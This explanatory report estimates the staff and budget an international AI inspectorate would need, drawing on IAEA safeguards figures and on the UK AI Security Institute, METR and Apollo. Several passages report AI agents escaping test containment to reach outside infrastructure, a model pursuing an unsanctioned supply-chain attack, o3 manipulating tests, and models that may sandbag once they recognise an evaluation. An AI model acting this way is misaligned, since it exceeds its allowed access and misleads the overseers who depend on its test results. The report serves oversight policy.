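# Staffing and Costs of Capability Testing by an International AI Inspectorate

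## What would an international AI inspectorate test, and what work does a test involve?

An international AI inspectorate is a proposed body that would have its own technical staff and the right, under an agreement between states, to test AI models. A model is the program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them.

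The inspectorate would test what AI models can do. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks in a field such as biology, cyber operations or AI research and measure how well it performs. This differs from testing how the model usually behaves, such as whether it refuses improper requests. A model that always refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and that ability matters if somebody steals the model's weights or gets around its refusals.

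No international AI inspectorate exists. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Program official, pointed out in a 2026 opinion article that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine a developer's work. His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Its headcount and budget are the obvious first comparison for an AI body.

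### The proposals, and where they stood in December 2026

Accascina proposes that the UN use assets it already has, such as its International Computing Center, to set up a small standing evaluation unit as part of UN80, its current reform programme. Developers would extend their existing voluntary agreements with the national institutes in London and Washington to cover the unit. Inspectors would presumably run tests themselves, as those institutes do. Accascina gives no headcount or budget.

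Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a harder case, in which two rival governments, each with the means to cheat, want to check each other's models. The tester has to know that the model under test is the one the other side really uses, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test itself has to be a good one. To confirm the model's identity and protect secrets, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would do less testing and would instead confirm that the weights match, agree on the code and read the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could hold out against a determined state, but they think physical access, with inspectors inside the data centre, can often make up for missing technology. They also raise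 the possibility that, given favourable developments in AI, an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the evaluation and reveal only the result.

As a middle course, inspectors could sit beside the developer's own testers and watch. This needs fewer people than running the tests, but the company under inspection still chooses the tasks and how much effort to put into them. Scher and Thiergart would also send inspectors to data centres to count chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay there. That work needs different skills from testing models.

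Governments have agreed to much less than testing each other's models. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

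At their talks in Shenzhen, the United States and China reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but neither side appears to have published a result by early December. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, they had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14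 and 15 December, but VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and an inspectorate with rights of access would surely count as that.

The multilateral bodies are no closer. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is unsettled who would have the power to enforce anything. The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China first proposed in 2025 and that plans a Shanghai headquarters, has held its first summit. The Iranian contributions in Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* covered ethics, access to computing power and military use, but did not mention testing models.

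Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). This is a strong objection to a body that promises to find every dangerous model, but a weaker one to a body that tests the models a few large companies openly release. Accascina concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing shows much interest in letting outsiders into its laboratories, but argues that nuclear inspection looked just as impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. One precedent is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the present reluctance is permanent.

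### One task from start to finish

Models take in and produce text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and developers charge by the token. The token budget is the most tokens that testers let a model use on one attempt at a task. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools and a large enough token budget. An expert red team is a group of specialists who probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or failures. A testing agent is an AI system that does some of this work on another model.

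A capability evaluation takes five kinds of work, and they fall differently on a budget.

| Kind of work | Paid once, then kept up | Paid again with every model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tests | Tasks, answers, human baselines | Little, until tasks wear out |
| Gaining access and setting up | Legal terms, sealed test computers | Connection, version checks, trial runs |
| Eliciting | Basic scaffold code | Most of the work |
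| Running and grading | Grading software | Computing, review of attempts |
| Judging and reporting | Thresholds, report format | The judgement and the report |

One example is a cyber task that would take a skilled specialist about 20 hours. This figure and the others in the example are assumptions. To succeed, the model must find and return a line of text hidden in a practice network that has no connection to real systems.

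Someone first has to build the network, hide the text and write the instructions. A colleague then tries the task to check that it can be solved and that no shortcut gives the answer away, since one misplaced file can cut a 20-hour task to 20 minutes. Testers also need a human baseline to support the 20-hour estimate, which means measuring the time or success rate of skilled people on the same task. If three specialists each spend 20 hours, the baseline for one task takes 60 hours, or 3.75% of a 1,600-hour working year. A useful test needs many tasks of different lengths, because one task shows only whether a model is above or below a single level of difficulty.

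The inspectorate can reuse a task on every later model, so it pays for the design only once. But tasks become less useful over time. A task's solution may leak onto the internet and end up in the next model's training data. Or the best models may solve nearly every task in the set, which is called saturation, and the scores then no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

Next, the inspectorate must agree on terms for access to the model with the developer and probably with the developer's government. In June 2026 a US directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An inspectorate with staff from many countries would have lost access on the first day unless the agreement between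 states had covered this case. The version on public sale may also refuse cyber work, and a low score would then reflect the refusals more than the model's skill, so the testers would have to ask the developer for a version that does not refuse.

Setting up a test also includes containing the AI system, and containment has failed recently. Biometric Update reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 got out of their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that a configuration error at Anthropic gave systems under evaluation internet access, through which they reached other organisations' systems. If an inspectorate's test spilled into a member state's computers, the problem would be diplomatic as well as technical. The inspectorate would have to buy and maintain sealed test computers, and each time it tested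 a more capable model, its staff would have to reconsider whether the seal would hold.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance on the task. Early runs often fail because a command times out, the scaffold cuts off a long output, or the token budget runs out halfway. A tester reads the record of the attempt step by step, works out whether the model lacked the skill or a tool broke, fixes what is broken and runs the task again. A network security specialist may notice that the model nearly reached the answer and would have succeeded with a different tool. If the testers set the token budget too low for a 20-hour task, the result reflects the budget rather than the model's ability. Testers have to repeat most of this work for every model, because the prompts and tools that work best for one can hold back its successor.

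It is also hard to know when to stop testing. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluations is at such an early stage that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems, even with the right model in a secure environment. For a sufficiently advanced system, it may be impossible to prove that testers have elicited its abilities sufficiently, because they can show that an ability exists by eliciting it but have no comparable way to show that no undiscovered abilities remain.

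Once the set-up is stable, the testers run the task repeatedly, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Grading the cyber task is easy because a short program compares the model's answer with the hidden text. A biology task that asks for a written plan would need a biologist to read every answer. Even for the cyber task, someone should read a sample of the successes to check for shortcuts and a sample of the failures to check for broken tools.

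The number of attempts depends on what the inspectorate wants to claim. If a model's true chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 26% for 10 attempts and about 6% for 50. So ten straight failures cannot rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. Going from 10 attempts to 50 mostly adds computing costs, with some extra review. More attempts cannot make up for poor elicitation, though, because a problem such as a broken tool affects every attempt.

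Suppose instead that the model succeeds on four attempts out of ten. A government can't do much with that figure on its own. Someone has to judge whether it crosses a threshold that the member states have agreed, how far a result from a practice network with no defenders applies to a real one, and whether more elicitation would have raised the score. The developer will want to contest the judgement, and states with rival interests will read it closely. The report needs enough detail to be credible, but not so much that it could serve as instructions. The inspectorate can reuse the thresholds and report format, but it has to make a new judgement for each model.

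### Why the headcount matters

An inspectorate that is short of staff can still issue a report on every model by making fewer attempts at each task, stopping elicitation early, reusing old tasks or borrowing the developer's scaffold. Reusing old tasks can make a model look more capable than it is if its training data contained the answers. Most of the other shortcuts make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more serious error for a body meant to detect dangerous abilities.

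Readers of a test report would have trouble telling how thorough the test was. Accascina observes that developers submit to testing partly because it gives them a credential to cite and a defence against the charge that nobody oversees them. He wants to extend that assurance from the two states that now have it to the other 191, most of which could not repeat the test to check it. If a small team ran the cyber task ten times after an afternoon of elicitation and certified that the model had no dangerous cyber ability, the certificate would look the same as one based on months of work.

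A government deciding whether to allow a release wants to know what the model can do when someone competent tries hard to draw out its capabilities. Even a provisional answer requires enough staff time for elicitation and test design. A small inspectorate could work within its limits without overclaiming, either by reporting only that a model failed ten attempts with a particular scaffold and token budget, or by testing a few models thoroughly and leaving the rest untested.

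## How many people and how much money does the nuclear inspectorate use?

The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors to nuclear sites, supported by nearly 600 other people in the same department. Their work, called safeguards, is to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency has budgeted €171.4 million for safeguards in 2026, excluding voluntary contributions. Ratios such as the number of support staff per inspector are a reasonable starting point for an AI inspectorate, but ratios such as the cost per site would be badly misleading, because nuclear material changes slowly and inspectors can measure it in much the same way for decades.

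### Inspectors and support staff

Published counts of IAEA inspectors differ. The IAEA Bulletin describes a Department of Safeguards of around 870 people, with a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites. The German technology site heise online puts the number of inspectors at 350 in the headline *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

The word "core" probably explains much of the gap. The IAEA's Board must approve each inspector, and the state they will visit must accept them. Managers and analysts who seldom travel may also have this approval, so a list of everyone authorised to inspect would be longer than a list of those who regularly do. This is a guess about heise's number, which may also come from a different year or a looser definition. The lower count suits questions about workload because it covers the people who do most of the travelling,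 and 350 can serve as an upper bound.

The department had 848 staff from 95 countries in 2023, according to the IAEA's fact sheet for that year. Subtracting the 275 inspectors leaves 573 people, or about 2.1 support staff per inspector. If 350 of the staff are inspectors, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

The support staff have a lot of work because inspectors' visits supply only part of the evidence. In 2023 the department collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. It also checked 26,000 seals, bought 1,768 satellite images and kept 1,376 surveillance cameras running. Technicians maintain the equipment, laboratories analyse the samples, and a group of specialists for each state compares the results with that state's accounts of its material.

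The IAEA also needs some spare staff, because a new recruit who replaces an experienced inspector needs at least half a year of training. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 11 new inspectors completed a six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had begun one in March.

States can also refuse particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that this directly and seriously affected the agency's work there, particularly at enrichment plants. An AI inspectorate should expect the same tactic. If it had only one biology specialist and the host state rejected that person, it would have no biology specialist to send.

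### The workload in a year

According to the agency's fact sheet, in 2023 the department carried out 3,136 verification activities and spent 14,302 days in the field. It had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations to cover. Its regular budget was €162 million, and voluntary contributions added €28 million.

The agency's definition of a field day includes the travel and rest that go with an inspection. Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, said in an IAEA news item that inspectors had spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites, but they must have spent less time there than that.

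The table below shows ratios of the 2023 figures. Where a row has two results, the lower one counts only the regular budget and the higher one also includes voluntary contributions.

| Ratio for 2023 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field days per inspector | 14,302 ÷ 275 | 52 |
| Field days per site | 14,302 ÷ 1,367 | 10.5 |
| Field days per verification activity | 14,302 ÷ 3,136 | 4.6 |
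| Staff per site | 848 ÷ 1,367 | 0.62 |
| Cost per field day | €162m or €190m ÷ 14,302 | €11,300 or €13,300 |
| Cost per site | €162m or €190m ÷ 1,367 | €118,500 or €139,000 |
| Cost per member of staff | €162m or €190m ÷ 848 | €191,000 or €224,000 |

If 350 people share the travel, each spends 41 days a year in the field instead of 52. Even the staff whose job is to visit sites are therefore away for only one calendar day in nine, or one in seven if the figure is 52. The cost per field day is much higher than the price of sending one inspector to a site for a day, because it includes a share of the cost of laboratories, cameras and analysts.

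The 2026 budget comes to about €12,000 per 2023 field day and about €132,000 per site, using the agency's rounded count of 1,300 sites for 2024. Both figures fall within the ranges in the table, but they mix years and leave out voluntary contributions, so the 2023 ratios are safer.

The ratios have also been stable. Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* gives figures that appear to cover 2018: 13,612 field days, 1,314 sites and a regular budget of €138.6 million. That is 10.4 field days per site, almost the same as in 2023, and €10,200 per field day. The regular budget per field day rose by about 11% over the five years to 2023. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 24% between 2010 and 2018, or less than 3% a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. IAEA managers can therefore forecast a year's workload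 fairly well by adding a few per cent to the previous year's.

More recent years are harder to compare. In 2024 the IAEA again carried out more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 sites. Its report on 2025 went to the Board in June 2026, where Japan supported releasing part of it, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*). But Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 and the inspectors had to leave, heise reports. In June 2026 the agency's Director General said that all field verification in Iran had stopped in February (IAEA (2026)). If inspectors spend fewer days in the field and the budget stays the same, the cost per field day rises even if the inspectors are just as efficient.

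This effort gives more assurance about some states than others. The agency applied safeguards in 189 states in 2023 and concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 74 of them. In another 107, it could conclude this only about declared material. Of those 107 states, 45 had not brought into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places and information. The other 62 had one in force, but the agency had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material. More inspectors would not help much in the 45 states without a protocol in force, because the limit there is legal. An AI inspectorate with access only to the models that developers declare would face a similar limit, however many staff it had.

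### Who pays for inspections and who pays for new methods

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates 39% of the agency's €436.1 million operational regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. Member states fund the regular budget through required contributions. The agency's secretariat had proposed letting the budget rise with prices (zero real growth), but member states agreed only to keep it at the same number of euros from year to year (zero nominal growth).

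That decision took €51 million out of the proposed budget over two years, or 3.8% a year. The agency found €4.4 million in efficiencies over the same period, less than a tenth of the reduction. If the costs of verification rise by 3.8% in a year while its budget stays at €171.4 million, the budget loses about €6.5 million in purchasing power. At the 2023 regular cost of €191,000 per head, that would pay for 34 staff. The agency may cut fewer posts than that, since it can also save on travel or equipment. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, quotes the Director General's chief of cabinet complaining that inspectors are now expected to fly for ten hours in economy class and then inspect a plant. She also notes that the agency has so far escaped the sharp cuts that have hit other multilateral bodies.

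The verification budget leaves out management and administration, which a new inspectorate would have to pay for itself. The IAEA budgets €94.6 million for these separately. If we assume that the agency's other programmes share this cost in proportion to their size, it adds about 28% to each of them. For 2023, that would add €45 million to the regular safeguards budget. With voluntary contributions, the total would be about €235 million, or €277,000 per member of the safeguards staff.

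The regular budget pays for inspections, but the development of new methods depends heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind help. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top-priority capabilities for which the department needs outside support, including ways to inspect small modular reactors and to determine the age of uranium in environmental samples. For 2026, the agency as a whole has €159.4 million of operational activities that the regular budget does not cover, so it will have to look for donors.

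Voluntary contributions of €28 million made up only 15% of the department's money in 2023, but the department relies on others more than that share suggests, because most of the cost of the outside support it receives falls on other budgets. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission supported it through 281 separate tasks. A network of 26 qualified laboratories outside the agency helps to analyse samples. Member states also let inspectors train at their nuclear plants, which the agency could hardly build itself. The UK government says its programme provides expert staff for specialised work that the IAEA cannot fund through a permanent post.

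Some of the states that help the agency are also subject to its inspections. The agency deals with this partly by running regular comparison exercises to check the quality of laboratories' results. An AI inspectorate could check the national institutes in London and Washington in the same way, by giving both the same model and the same test and seeing whether they reach the same score.

Private money would be more awkward. The department is exploring a fund that could take contributions from companies, but in AI the companies with the most money and relevant skill are the developers whose models the inspectorate would test.

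Equipment is another long-term cost. In mid-2025 the department had about 55,600 items in use, which had cost over €259 million, more than one and a half times its 2023 regular budget. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacement costs will exceed the funding it has historically received for them.

### The agency's plans to use AI

The department has an initiative called SGAi to find and adopt uses for AI in its work, mainly to save time. A parallel initiative, SGLean, aims to simplify procedures and automate repetitive tasks. Both are responses to a growing workload and a tight budget.

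The most concrete example so far is the review of surveillance camera footage. Deep-learning software now helps inspectors pick out the images that could show whether anyone moved nuclear material. By June 2025 the agency had authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports a substantial reduction in review time but gives no figure. Eight facilities are few compared with 1,367 sites, although many of those sites have no cameras.

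The department has also introduced an offline chatbot that runs on its own computers. The department uses machine learning to collect information from open sources, which an analyst then checks. At spent-fuel ponds, a partly autonomous robot records the faint blue light that used fuel gives off in water, so staff spend less time near the radiation.

All of these tools help people review evidence of a kind they already understand. A fuel pond looks much the same from one month to the next, so software can learn what a normal image looks like and flag the exceptions. Similar software might help an AI inspectorate read the records of test runs faster. The IAEA's experience offers little evidence about whether AI could design a test for an ability that nobody has measured before, since its inspectors rarely need such a test.

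### Which ratios would carry over to an AI inspectorate?

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical signals that stay the same throughout their careers. Uranium-235, the uranium isotope used in bombs, emits gamma rays at about 186 kiloelectronvolts and has a half-life of around 700 million years. The International Atomic Energy Agency also counts nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It had 235,939 of them under safeguards in 2023. There is no equivalent unit for an AI model's skill at cyber operations or biology, and the tasks used to measure that skill become less useful over time.

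Seals also save nuclear inspectors a lot of work. If the seal on a cask is intact, an inspector can rely on the last measurement of its contents. Sealing a model's weights would show only that the weights had not changed. The model might still do more than it could last year, because somebody has written a better scaffold or allowed it a larger token budget. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to retest some models whose weights had not changed.

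The analogy with nuclear inspection has some merit, because the IAEA also has to invent new methods. Finland is building a deep underground store for spent fuel, and inspectors will need to verify material they can no longer reach. Floating reactors and molten salt reactors pose other problems. But the agency knows about these facilities years in advance. Sweden expects to start building a plant to encapsulate its spent fuel in 2028, and the agency is already working on the inspection equipment. An AI inspectorate would probably get a few months' notice, at most, of what a new model can do.

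The chemical weapons inspectorate resembles the nuclear one in this respect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared chemical plants under an international treaty. It is smaller than the IAEA's safeguards department, with perhaps 500 staff and €80 million a year, or €160,000 per head. These are round numbers assumed for scale. Its inspectors look for listed chemicals, and the treaty's members first agreed to change that list in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. A list of dangerous AI abilities, and the tasks that test for them, would be out of date much sooner.

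The ratio of support staff to inspectors is the figure that applies best to an AI inspectorate. An AI inspectorate would also need people to maintain equipment, protect secrets, check results and deal with governments, so 1.4 to 2.1 support staff for each tester is a sensible first assumption. Automation might lower this ratio, and the need for sealed test computers might raise it. The 28% for management and administration should also apply, since any international body has to hire staff, pay them and account for its money. A small body might need more than 28%, because it would spread the cost of a legal office or a building over fewer people.

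An AI inspectorate would cost at least as much per member of staff as the nuclear inspectorate. The nuclear figure of €191,000 to €224,000 includes laboratories, travel and some equipment, but no computing for running AI models. People who can test a frontier model can usually earn more at a company that builds one than on an international civil servant's salary, so the AI inspectorate would have to pay above the usual scale or accept that many of its staff would soon leave.

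The IAEA's way of deciding where to send its inspectors is also worth borrowing. For each state, it estimates how long every possible route to a bomb would take, and it gives more attention to short routes, especially those that use the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied a revised version of this procedure to 45 states, almost all of which could expect the same number of field activities or fewer. An AI inspectorate could likewise test the most capable models thoroughly and the rest lightly, although it would have much less information for deciding which models belonged in which group.

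Field days per inspector and cost per field day are of little use for estimating the staff and money needed to test AI. Testers could do most of their work from an office if the developer gave them remote access, and even inspectors inside a data centre would spend their days very differently from inspectors at a fuel plant.

The IAEA's cost per site, €139,000, is the most misleading of these ratios to apply to AI models, because it would fund much less testing per model than it appears to. The IAEA has 0.62 staff per site, including support staff, which is about 990 hours a year at 1,600 hours per person. The human baseline for one 20-hour cyber task takes 60 hours, so 990 hours would cover 16 baselines and nothing else. The IAEA manages with so few hours per site because it designed its methods long ago and uses them across more than a thousand sites. An AI inspectorate might test only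 a few dozen models a year, and it would have to spread the cost of new tests over those.

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget and uses voluntary contributions to develop new methods. This split would be especially bad for an AI inspectorate to copy. If the IAEA's donors stopped paying for new methods, its inspectors could still measure uranium with their existing detectors, at least until the equipment wore out. An AI inspectorate that relied on donors for test design could run out of useful tests within a year or two of losing that funding. It would need to pay its test designers from its regular budget, which would buy a little less each year under zero nominal growth.

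## How many people do today's AI testing bodies use per model?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had roughly three to seven person-years of technical staff for each model it has tested, counting a person-year as 1,600 hours. It probably spends one to three of those person-years measuring what each model can do. The other main testing bodies appear to have published too little for a similar estimate.

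### Staff, budgets and output

On its website, the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. The page is undated, but it names the same leaders as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so both probably describe 2026. The article gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which looks too low because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The calculations below use 100 technical staff.

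The budget is about £660,000 per technical employee. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000, so technical salaries probably take up less than a quarter of it. The rest has to cover the other teams, computing and outside research, including a grants programme of more than £15 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Assuming the institute spends it over four years, its annual budget would rise by £30 million, or 45%.

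The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. The New York Times says it will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts its operational budget at $15 million. At an assumed $300,000 per employee, including computing, those budgets would pay for 33 to 50 people. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would pay for about 330 people.

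Counting the models CAISI has tested is harder. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. A count of published assessments would therefore give only a minimum. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does list CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

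Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do much of the independent testing. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive their developers or users. The number of models tested is a poor measure of METR's output. METR lists five pieces of work with developers between March and August 2026, and two are reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In one, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. METR wrote both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. A review like this takes less work than a new set of tests, but the reviewers depend on the developer's evidence.

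The table leaves a cell blank where there is no usable figure.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Models tested | Known size of a single job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical (undated); roughly 100 in all (May 2026) | £66m (undated) | More than 30 in total (about the end of 2025) | |
| US CAISI | | About $10m (May 2026) or $15m (undated) | | |
| EU AI Office, model-safety staff | | | | |
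| METR | | | | One person for three weeks (March 2026); six people at Anthropic (October 2026) |
| Apollo Research | | | | Six people at OpenAI for four months (announced November 2026) |

The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. It also employs people who write guidance and support industry, so its total headcount would be a poor measure of how many people there can test a model.

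### Person-years per model

The AI Security Institute says it tested more than 30 models in its first two years. It began in November 2023 with few staff and has grown since, so dividing today's headcount by the number of models it tests per year overstates the staff used per model. The table shows staff per model based on today's headcount and on an assumed average of 50 people over the two years.

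| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested per year | 30 ÷ 2 | 15 |
| Person-years per model, 100 technical staff | 100 ÷ 15 | 6.7 |
| Person-years per model, 50 technical staff | 50 ÷ 15 | 3.3 |
| Share of staff who measure capabilities (assumption) | 3 ÷ 7 | 43% |
| Capability person-years per model | 3.3 × 43% to 6.7 × 43% | 1.4 to 2.9 |

The 43% comes from the institute's own list of seven research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Three of them (cyber misuse, autonomy and human influence) are mainly about what models can do. The calculation assumes that each area has the same number of staff. The true share may be higher, because the list gives only examples and omits chemistry and biology, where the institute does a good deal of work.

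Even 1.4 to 2.9 person-years probably overstates the work on each model, because people in those areas also do research that isn't tied to any particular release. The AI Security Institute published two such studies on one day in October 2026, one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information and the other on filtering the training data of protein models. It also writes and maintains Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. An inspectorate could use Inspect without paying to develop it, but would still need to do some research to decide what to test.

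The AISI figures may also understate the staff an inspectorate would need, because AISI does only part of the testing a model receives. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, and of whether it schemes against its developers. Developers also run their own tests and hire specialists by the hour. An inspectorate that could not rely on this work would have to repeat some of it.

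AISI's work on Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, suggests that testing one model can take little labor once the tasks exist. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. If 20 testers, an assumed number, worked eight hours on each of those days, they spent 960 hours, or 0.6 person-years. The total could be higher if the institute had the model before the announcement. One of the tests it ran that spring, on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

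Unplanned work, such as investigating incidents, adds to the total. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other systems rely on. Investigating an incident like this probably takes specialists away from testing the next model, and a small inspectorate would have few other people to assign.

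### How long testers had before release

In April 2025 METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR said it expected that higher scores were possible with "more elicitation effort", so its results were closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the models could do. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and checking for this takes up more of testers' limited time.

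Access to the models does not seem to have been the main problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on safety, that outside testers received both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. Extra versions don't help much, though, if testers have no time to examine them. Money can also limit a test. AISI has warned that tests with low token budgets may understate models' cyber ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

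Some gaps would remain even with several more weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release leaves gaps because a model may do harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is in a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does support the argument, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation.

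A model's awareness of the test is probably the most serious of the three for a body that measures capabilities, because a model that deliberately underperforms gets the same low score as one that lacks the skill. Apollo Research already works on related questions before release. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier pre-release versions.

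Testers may also lack information about training. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't learn how developers train the leading models, although the institute says on its website that it has privileged access to developers' "development approaches". Testers who cannot see the training data have to write new tasks to check whether answers leaked into it, which takes staff time.

### The embedded evaluators

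In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Unlike outside testers, embedded evaluators would watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

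Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

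Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months (two person-years), according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and test its monitoring, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds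 Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026 and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will work with at least one internal model, but Transluce can publish results only on released models.

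Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has chosen good evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise, which seems fair given the terms.

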